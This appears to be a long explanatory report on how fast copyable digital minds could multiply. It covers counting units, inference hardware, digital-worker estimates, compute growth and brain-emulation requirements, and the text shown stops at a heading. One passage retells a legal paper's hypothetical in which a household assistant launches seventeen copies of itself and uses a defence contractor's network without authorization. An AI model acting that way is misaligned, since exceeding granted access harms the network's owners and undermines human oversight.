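# How fast populations of digital minds could grow by copying

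## What copyable minds are and how their numbers are counted

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The term covers AI models and, if anyone ever builds them, emulations of human brains. It does not imply that either kind is conscious. Anyone who has a digital mind's file can copy it as quickly as any other file of that size, so a population of such minds could grow far faster than a human one. How much faster depends on hardware, money and law, because a copy does nothing until somebody pays for a computer to run it.

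AI models are the kind of copyable mind that exists today. A company trains a large neural network on text and other data, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Computers use the weights to answer questions, write code or carry out long tasks. A brain emulation would instead be a computer model of a particular person's brain. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), describes how to make one and calls the procedure "uploading". Scientists would first learn how small units of brain tissue, such as synapses or cells, change state in response to their neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

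### Files and running copies

Hanson distinguished two uses for a file of an upload's state. The upload could keep the file as a backup and resume in a new brain and body after a fatal accident, which would leave the population unchanged. Or someone could load the file into a second computer while the first keeps running, which would create a second mind. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. AI companies already do something close to the second when they use one set of weights to run many conversations at once, each with its own text and task.

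A running copy is one separate, active execution of a digital mind. Stored backups do not count as running copies, however many there are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) treats exact and rapid reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, provided the hardware is available.

### The counting identity

Three quantities fix the number of running copies:

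*number of running copies = total compute × share used for minds ÷ compute per mind*

Compute means processing capacity, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. Because AI chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on paper, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

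Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, applies the identity to round numbers. If the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2050, their owners devote 0.1% of that to digital minds, and each mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the chips can run 20,000 minds. (Shiller writes "two thousand" by mistake; the figure beside it is 2 × 10⁴.) If each mind needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure that Epoch AI uses for the human brain, the same chips can run 20 million. A mind occupies about 500 H100s in the first case and about half of one in the second.

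The identity is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its inputs. The "total" is easy to overestimate because chips are rated by their peak performance and fall well short of it in use. For models answering users, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI got between 5% and 30% of the rated figure. A calculation that starts from peak capacity without accounting for this loss will overstate the population several times over.

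### What counts as one mind

Measuring compute per mind also requires deciding where one mind ends and the next begins. A person's body marks that boundary, but an AI model has several possible boundaries, which give different counts even in simple cases.

In an example of Shiller's, a single model on a single cluster of chips holds conversations with a hundred people, each of whom regards it as a friend. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out four candidates for what counts as the individual, following the philosopher David Chalmers, and explains what is awkward about each.

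- The model itself is an abstract object, and it behaves very differently in different conversations.
- The physical instance is the model on a particular piece of hardware. But one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can run on several machines.
- The virtual instance is one model's run through one conversation. It breaks off if the service switches to a different model halfway, for example from a standard model to a slower one that reasons at length.
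- The thread is the whole conversation, including any such switches, held together because each virtual instance takes over the context from the last.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours an entity tied to the conversation over both the abstract model and the hardware. Another possibility is to count characters. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a view that groups together all stretches of conversation in which the same model shows the same persona, whoever the user is. The table adds one assumption, also from Shiller, that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week.

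| What counts as one | Number in the example |
|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| The physical instance | 1, if the cluster counts as a unit |
| The persona | 1 if all the friends share a character, 100 if each has its own |
| The thread | 100 |
| The virtual instance | 100, or 200 if every conversation switches models once |
| The copy active at an average moment | 3 or 4 |

The figure in the last row is 100 friends × 6 hours ÷ 168 hours in a week, or about 3.6. Shiller counts by role, as the users would, and gets 100.

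The right unit depends on the purpose of the count. The model is a useless unit for measuring growth, because the count would stay at one however many chips its owner bought. Active executions are the natural choice, since each takes up memory and processing time. Lawyers need a different unit, because a penalty deters only if it falls on the entity whose goals led to the offence, and neither the model nor the conversation reliably matches that entity. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and works with several other AI systems on the job. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorization. Nobody can establish which AI was responsible, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are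 eighteen agents or one. The paper proposes that the legal unit be a registered company run by AIs, which would have a human owner and could contain any number of running copies.

### Speed, work and welfare

A count of copies does not measure how fast each one thinks. Software can run faster on more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom, citing later work by Hanson, hold that doubling the speed at first takes about twice the hardware, but that further increases take proportionally more as speed nears the limits of the technology. Until then, one mind at ten times human speed uses about as much hardware as ten minds at human speed. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives human-speed equivalents. Within the proportional range, a given amount of hardware supports a fixed number of these equivalents, which can be divided among few fast copies or many slow ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*,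 part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, had a leading company running about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed in late 2027, or about 50 million human-speed equivalents. The company could in principle have run far more copies on the same hardware at a lower speed.

Economists care more about output, so they count digital workers. One digital worker is enough running AI to do the work of one human employee, on tasks the AI can do. Estimates of how many workers an AI system equals are rough. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* started from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 model processed 19 trillion tokens a day. A token is a unit of text a little shorter than an English word. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would match 80 million workers. But a model may achieve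 less with each token than a person does. On software tasks that take a human an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, its daily tokens would do the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

If Epoch AI had divided the same hardware by the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of a brain, the answer would have been about 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as a 500-fold gap, but by its own figures the gap is about 70-fold. The choice of method thus changes the result more than several years of chip production would.

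The count also depends on whether it measures agents running at once or the hours they work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works the hours of 4.2 employees. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once. Li and Bye count by hours and equate the same hardware to 140 to 700 million full-time workers.

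The last measure is welfare capacity, meaning how much the combined lives of these minds could go well or badly for them. Shiller cites a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad that asked experts how long after the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all such minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. Caviola and Saad counted only minds with experiences, so a billion running copies without experience would add nothing to the total, while a smaller number of minds with very intense experiences could outweigh humanity. Theories that base welfare on desires instead of experiences would give a different total for the same population. Shiller avoids this dispute by scoring systems from 1 to 3 on each of five outward traits, including stable goals and the ability to learn. A system's weight is the square of its total score, so a system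 with 10 points counts about twice as much as one with 7. The squaring reflects a judgment that the traits reinforce each other, and a different exponent could be defended.

### Alive at once and ever created

Human demographers can mostly pass from the number of people alive to the number of births without great surprises, because human lifespans vary within narrow bounds. Running copies can last seconds or decades. In a population of steady size,

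*number created in a period = number running at once × length of the period ÷ average lifespan*

If a million copies run at any moment and each lasts a year, their owners create a million a year. If each lasts an hour, they create about 8.8 billion a year on the same hardware, more than the number of humans now alive. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure favours short lives. An owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, and has a reason to whenever the newer one earns more on the same chips.

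Whether a mind ends when a session ends depends on what counts as one mind. If a user resumes a conversation a week later, the thread is the same but the session is new, so counting sessions gives two minds, while counting threads gives one. A claim about "trillions of digital minds" can't be checked unless it specifies what counts as one mind and the time span covered. The number of minds running at once is the count that chips and electricity directly limit.

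### Growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double at that rate:

*doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (growth factor per year)*

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles every 0.58 years, or seven months. A population of one million copies growing at that pace would pass 390 million after five years and 150 billion after ten.

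The number of copies can grow at a different pace from compute because the other two terms of the identity can also change. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore came to support about 1.8 times as many agents. Such gaps can arise partly because running a model depends on moving data in and out of memory as well as on arithmetic speed.

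In a classic 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that the upload population could grow as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies for it, "if funds could be found to pay these factories". Enough uploads would also have to want copies, be able to afford them and be allowed to make them. Hanson expected the main limits on reproduction to become economic and political, so growth depends partly on whether a copy can earn enough to cover its costs.

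A copy of an upload has the original's skills from its first moment, whereas producing a human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and about two decades of raising and training. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that averaged nine children per family for a century. Even if all of those children had survived and married within the group, with 25 years to a generation, the community would have doubled only about every twelve years. A population of copies can grow as quickly as industry can add hardware to run them.

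Hanson's formula underestimates how fast the number of minds can grow, because it ties growth to new factories, while the share of compute used for minds can change suddenly. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who points out that the computers that train a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. A new kind of mind could thus go from no running copies to millions without any new chips. Once all compute is used for minds, more copies require more chips or software that needs less compute for each mind.

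## How many copies of an AI model the world's chips can run

The amount of hardware each copy of an AI model needs depends on how many other copies share it. A single conversation with a large language model occupies a group of expensive chips but leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. Running hundreds of conversations on the same chips costs little more than running one, until the chips reach the limit of their arithmetic capacity or memory speed. A figure for "copies per chip" therefore means little without the number of users, the speed each user gets and the length of text the model has to keep track of.

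### How a server handles many conversations

Before answering requests, a server loads the model's weights into the fast memory attached to its chips. To produce text, the chips must repeatedly move those weights from memory into their arithmetic units. The rate at which they can move data is their memory bandwidth.

A model answers a request in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in it. These results form the KV (key-value) cache, which lets the model refer back to earlier text without processing it again. In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the weights and that conversation's entire cache, then add an entry for the new token. All the copies on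 a server share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache.

A model uses chips efficiently when it reads, because each weight loaded from memory is used for thousands of input tokens. Writing for one user is very inefficient, because the chips have to load all the weights again for each token. The essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100 chips. Loading the weights takes 27 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes about 0.05, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time.

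Servers get around this by batching. They compute the next step of many conversations together, applying each weight to all of them once it is loaded from memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares this to putting several passengers on one bus. Each may travel a little more slowly than in a car, but the cost per passenger falls steeply.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI quantified this for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. In Epoch AI's standard request, a user submits 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Writing those 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, so the rack spends 0.87 seconds moving weights whether it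 has one user or several hundred.

Each user adds about half a millisecond of memory traffic for their own cache and roughly 1.3 milliseconds of arithmetic, most of it for reading the input. At first the arithmetic adds no time, because the server can read new users' inputs on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle waiting for the memory. But the arithmetic grows faster than the memory traffic, and on these rounded figures it would catch up at about 1,100 users. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which allows for work that cannot overlap, gives about 870. At that number, the rack writes 870 times as much text as it would for one user, in about one and a half times the time. Beyond it, every new user slows the others down and total output stops rising.

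The first copy takes somewhat less server time than this suggests. Kimi K2.6 consists of many "experts", only some of which work on any given token, so a server with few users doesn't have to read all the weights from memory. That saving disappears at around 100 users, because together they need nearly all the experts.

Software can also get more out of the same hardware. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed when memory is the bottleneck, and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold once reading is included. Kimi K2.6 also compresses its cache, which greatly reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic.

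On paper, all this gives a little over 600,000 output tokens a second per rack. Real chips do worse, so Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent and reproducible benchmark. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and lost 5 milliseconds at every step. That lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. The correction may still be too small, because before fitting, the model overestimated the output of the measured runs fivefold on average. The error was smaller in runs with high output, but even the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full rack.

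### From tokens to copies

The human thinker in Section 1 used 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. A rack that writes 400,000 tokens a second therefore produces as much text as about 48,000 copies working at that speed. A company would normally run fewer, faster copies. Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, and at that speed the rack could run about 11,400 copies.

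A model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work, so counting the rack's human-speed streams of text may overstate how many workers it can replace. If Kimi K2.6 needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on software tasks, 100,000 to 1 million for an hour of human work, the rack would do the work of 1,400 to 14,000 people at any moment. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because the two models score close together on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but models of similar ability can differ a lot in how many tokens they use. Because the rack runs around the clock, it would replace 4,300 to 43,000 employees working eight-hour shifts on the tasks it can do.

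Running a few fast copies instead of many slow ones also changes the chips' total output, and for language models the loss soon grows steeply as speed increases. The AI 2027 forecast estimates two extremes for a model of 10 trillion parameters on a thousand specialized chips of a type projected for 2027. With as many conversations as the memory can hold, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the owner instead spreads the model across groups of ten chips and limits each group to ten conversations, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output drops from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

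### Why long texts reduce the number

The rack figures so far assume short requests. A copy that has read a large body of computer code, or has worked on one task for hours, uses much more of the rack's capacity, because its cache is larger and the chips must go through all of it for every token they write. Reading a long text also takes more computation per token. The model relates each token to those before it, so that part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, which Epoch AI takes as typical for coding agents, larger batches stop improving efficiency at about 130 users instead of 870.

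Long texts also fill up the memory. AI 2027 lists 192 gigabytes of fast memory for Nvidia's B200, the processor in these racks. A rack of 72 therefore has about 13.3 terabytes left after the model's weights are loaded. A conversation of 8,500 tokens needs about 280 megabytes of cache, so the rack can hold about 48,000 such conversations at once. At 128,000 tokens, each conversation needs about 4.2 gigabytes, and the rack can hold only about 3,200, however slowly they run.

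Most commercial use now looks more like the second case. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), who analyse chips for SemiAnalysis, report that long sessions by AI agents dominate the traffic on companies' servers. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Figures based on short requests therefore overstate how many copies could run doing the work that companies now mostly use them for.

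But the same reports point to an offsetting error, which is that Epoch AI treated every request as new. After each step, an agent submits its whole history again with a few lines added. If the server has kept the cache from the previous step, it can skip nearly all of that reading. In the agent sessions that Quilici and colleagues published as a benchmark, the server could reuse its cache for more than 95% of the context. Epoch AI therefore counted a lot of reading that a well-run server avoids, so its long-request estimates are probably too low for this kind of work. However, the server has to store the caches between steps, and Downing links their growth to a worsening shortage of memory chips.

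Token counts are also a poor measure of how much thinking models do. Published totals often combine the tokens a model generates with earlier text it rereads, and rereading a trillion tokens represents far less new work than generating a trillion.

### OpenAI's digital workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI started from GPT-5's daily tokens and did not model racks or caches. Epoch AI estimated those tokens from both hardware and usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. After allowing for low utilization, these could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, which led to a range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate started from the roughly 4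 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that uses the model directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave the median of 19 trillion.

Most of the uncertainty comes from converting these tokens into workers. The tokens-per-task figure is based only on software problems, and the number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work varies widely between kinds of work. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. The post also leaves out how fast each copy runs, and it accounts for the effect of long texts only through its broad allowance for low utilization.

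The bigger limitation is that the 7 million could do only what GPT-5 could do. A person who can't complete a task alone can often learn how or ask a colleague, but GPT-5 failed at many jobs no matter how many tokens it spent on them. The estimate therefore measures how much of certain kinds of work OpenAI's hardware could perform, not how many employees it could replace.

Epoch AI says there is a 500-fold gap between its result and a brain-based count, but its own figures give a gap of about 60-fold (or 70-fold after rounding). The 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. It would fit a headline figure of about 50 million workers, and the abstract of Epoch AI's post mentions "tens of millions".

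### The whole world's chips

At the end of 2025, the world had about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the newer GB300, which together made up roughly 40% of all AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that if all these chips served Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, or 500 million a second for requests of 128,000 tokens.

The table divides these totals in the same way as the single rack's.

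| What one copy does | One rack, short requests | GB200s and GB300s worldwide, short requests | The same chips, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 35 tokens a second for a user | 11,400 | 570 million | 14 million |
| Writes at human thinking speed | 48,000 | 2.4 billion | 60 million |
| Does a person's work at 100,000 tokens an hour | 14,400 | 720 million | 18 million |
| Does a person's work at 1 million tokens an hour | 1,440 | 72 million | 1.8 million |

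The largest number in the two worldwide columns is more than a thousand times the smallest, for the same chips and the same model. All of them are estimates of how many copies could run if owners stopped training new models and kept every chip supplied with work. They exclude 60% of the world's AI compute. Including it would multiply the totals by 2.5 if those chips ran as many copies per unit of rated speed. They probably run fewer, since many are older, and Li's comparison of agent capacity with raw compute suggests that newer hardware supports more agents per unit of rated speed.

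The number of copies depends about as much on the choice of model as on the length of the text. Kimi K2.6 was roughly as capable in 2026 as the best models had been in the summer of 2025. Its developer charged less than a seventh of the price of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model of April 2026, and Epoch AI infers that Kimi K2.6 is considerably smaller. Li and Bye, who started from the supply of memory, found that the chips manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. An owner who wants the best work may therefore have to run far fewer copies than one who chooses a small model to get as many minds as possible.

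### How fast the capacity grows

Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run copies of a fixed model, with a fixed length of text, grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every 6.8 months. The total arithmetic speed of AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Memory bandwidth is the main bottleneck for long requests, so capacity for those requests can grow at the bandwidth rate for a while, but in the long run the slower-growing resource must limit growth. When Epoch AI modelled short and long requests separately, it found little difference in growth.

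If this growth rate held through 2026, the same calculation would give between 1.7 billion and 68 billion tokens a second at the end of that year. Demand seems to be growing faster, at about tenfold a year, so the chips are unlikely to sit idle for lack of users in the near term.

More recent figures lie on both sides of 3.4. In November 2026, Li published a figure of 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity, a doubling time of 5.4 months. It uses an index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Raw compute grew only 2.6-fold in the same year. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Total compute cannot grow faster than sales for long, so unless sales growth speeds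 up, total compute will also end up growing about 2.5-fold a year. Capacity for copies will grow faster than that only as long as each new generation of chips supports more copies for its rated speed.

None of these rates includes software improvements. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from a smaller model, which lets the existing chips run more copies. Because the 3.4-fold rate is for a fixed model, it understates how fast the number of copies at a given level of ability could rise.

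### Switching hardware from training to running

A company that has just trained a model owns or rents far more hardware than it needs to run the first few copies. A rough calculation supports Amodei's figure of millions of instances, quoted in *Counting AGIs*. AI 2027 estimated that OpenAI's large 2024 training run would have used about 100,000 H100s for four months. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI implies about 15 digital workers per H100, so those chips could have run about 1.5 million.

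A company that already runs many copies would gain much less by moving its research compute to running models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and finds that the company split it about evenly between research and serving users. If OpenAI had used all of its research compute to run models, its number of copies would have doubled. Ordinary hardware growth of 3.4-fold a year produces the same doubling in seven months. The company could make this switch only once, and it would fall behind its competitors by doing so.

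Even "doubled" overstates the change, because not all of the research half goes to training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies use most of it for experiments, models they never release and generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). A model writing training data is a running copy by any definition in this report's first section, even though no customer talks to it. A count based only on customers' conversations omits such copies, so switching chips from research to serving customers would appear to create minds that were already running.

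The world as a whole could switch a larger share of its AI compute to running copies than any one company could. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five AI developers with the most hardware probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the other four divide their compute as OpenAI does, the five used less than a quarter of the world's total to run their models for users. Some of the rest was used to run other companies' language models, but a large part was used for tasks such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media. Using all of the world's AI compute to run copies might multiply their number by about four, which is equivalent to a little over a year's growth.

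### How a forecast of copies has held up

The most detailed public forecast of how many copies one company would run was published in April 2025 as part of AI 2027. In it, a leading company devotes 6% of its compute to AI systems that do research. The forecast's quarterly table lists 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. If human speed is 8.3 tokens a second, that is equivalent to about 8 million copies running at human speed at the start of 2027 and 31 million at the end. The forecast's summary rounds the year-end figures to a million copies at 50 times human speed.

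Those dates are still ahead, but the hardware assumptions can already be checked. AI 2027 projected that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were in operation. AI 2027 also projected that the leading company would average 1 million through 2025. OpenAI had close to that average, growing from about 390,000 to 1.74 million over the year. The projection for the leading company's compute spending was $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

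The forecast was about right on OpenAI's hardware and somewhat too low on its spending. It also looks too low for the world's total compute, which it assumed would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. At Li's rate of 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would become 52 million by the end of 2026.

The remaining inputs are guesses about models and decisions. AI 2027 assumed that the company would start 2027 with models of about 10 trillion parameters, shrink them to 2 trillion over the year while making them far more capable, and run them on chips of its own design. Its choice of 6% was also a judgment about what research needs. It assumed that the company would give six times as much compute to experiments by the end of 2027, on the grounds that extra researchers, human or artificial, soon run out of computers to test their ideas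 on.

Li and Bye's later estimate can be used to partly check the result. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents. Six percent of the leading company's compute would be about 0.9% of the world's at the end of 2027, and 0.9% of those agents is between 300,000 and 1.5 million. The forecast of 600,000 falls inside that range, although the two calculations assume different models and chips.

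## How much computing a brain emulation would need

An AI company can measure its model's size and speed, but nobody can do this for a human brain emulation because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology the software would have to include. One emulation might need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which a single H100 GPU can supply in theory, or it might need ten million times as much or more.

### Levels of detail

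An emulation has to behave like the original brain for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The software therefore has to track the physical features of the brain that hold memories and drive decisions, and experts disagree about which features those are.

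Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the number of operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second.

| What the software tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
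| 10¹¹ spiking neurons with 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ compartments (small sections of neurons) | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, so their figure of 10¹⁸ may be a mistake. An even coarser model, with 100,000 brain regions, would fit into 30 megabytes, but they did not estimate its FLOP/s.

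The model of neuron groups represents about a thousand neurons as one unit, so it loses the connections between individual neurons, and probably a person's particular memories too. A spiking model keeps those connections but treats each neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Real neurons have long branches that can process signals locally, so a compartment model divides each neuron into sections, each with its own voltage.

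Simulating a brain's molecules would take far more computing than using simpler models of its neurons. Researchers can usually simulate atoms for only nanoseconds, or at most a few microseconds, while many important processes in a neuron take milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular simulations to help set the parameters of those simpler models, but do not expect anyone to run a brain this way.

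### What the later estimates changed

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much compute would be enough to do any task a brain can do. One method added up the brain's signalling processes and gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another scaled up from artificial systems that already do part of the brain's work, such as vision. A third divided the brain's energy use by the least energy that physics allows per step, giving an upper limit near 10²² FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

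The 10¹⁵ figure is weak evidence about emulations, though, because Carlsmith was estimating only what it takes to match a person's abilities, and a computer can do that without containing the person's memories. The estimate also assumes that the right software exists and that memory and data transfer never slow it down.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two models. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, and its synapses grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use. Their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

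That is a thousand times less arithmetic than Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 compartment model needs, mostly because the newer model is coarser. The 2008 model assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds per neuron. Both of their models also leave out glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond, and lasting changes to synapses, without which an emulation could not form new memories.

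The group's own figures are also inconsistent. The full report estimates that emulating a mouse brain takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while the web summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵. If a human neuron needs as much computing as a mouse neuron does in the full report, a human brain needs between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, well below the 10¹⁹ in the summary.

The new report repeats the roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ and calls hardware requirements radically uncertain. It differs mainly on which part of the computer runs out first. Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be easier than processing, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and the links between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size.

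### How many minds the same chips could run

The 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²² operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, which runs at half the 8-bit speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so if every H100 equivalent has as much, the total is 1.6 million terabytes. The table shows both totals divided by Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements.

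| FLOP/s per mind | Minds the arithmetic allows | Minds the memory allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (groups of neurons) | 20 million | 32,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (spiking neurons) | 20,000 | 200 |
| 10²² (compartments) | 2 | 160 |

Going by arithmetic alone, the possible population varies by a factor of ten million, depending on how much computing each emulation needs. If the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about 13.5 years to grow by that factor. Uncertainty about neuroscience therefore affects a forecast of when there will be a million emulations more than any plausible error about chip production would.

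Memory limits reduce the range to between 2 and 32,000 minds, mostly by lowering the upper end. They also make it misleading to estimate the number of minds by dividing the chips' total computing speed by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Even if better software could run a model with every synapse at that speed, the synapses would still have to be stored. At 1 to 3 petabytes per mind, the same chips could hold about 500 to 1,600 minds instead of 20 million.

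Copies of an AI model mostly avoid needing separate memory by sharing their weights. Copies of an emulation could share whatever stays fixed, but an emulation that learns changes its own synapses, so each copy has to store its own. Running the copies slowly reduces the computing power they need but not the memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains.

Simulating a body and surroundings would take additional computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the body and several times that for a convincing environment, which they considered tiny compared with what the brain needs. That is true if each brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but if it needs 10¹⁵, the body and environment could increase the total by half.

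### Moving the data

Even when an emulation fits into memory, the chips may be unable to read it fast enough to run it in real time. An H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read its full memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model updates every connection once a millisecond, so chips whose memory is full of connection data would run it at least 27 times slower than real time. The 200 minds in the table would then do as much thinking as about 7 minds running at human speed.

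The links between chips are slower still. With 10¹⁵ connections among 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 10,000 connections, many of them to neurons on other chips. In a simulation that advances in fixed steps, every chip has to wait for the others' signals before starting the next step. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University ran a simplified model of all 86 billion human neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, 120 times slower than real time, and the connections between processors were the bottleneck.

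Hardware trends have made this worse. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that, over two decades, peak arithmetic speed grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 240-fold in ten years, memory bandwidth 10-fold and bandwidth between chips 5-fold. Memory may no longer be falling behind in AI chips, since Epoch AI found that their total memory bandwidth now grows faster than their arithmetic speed.

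### Brain-like hardware

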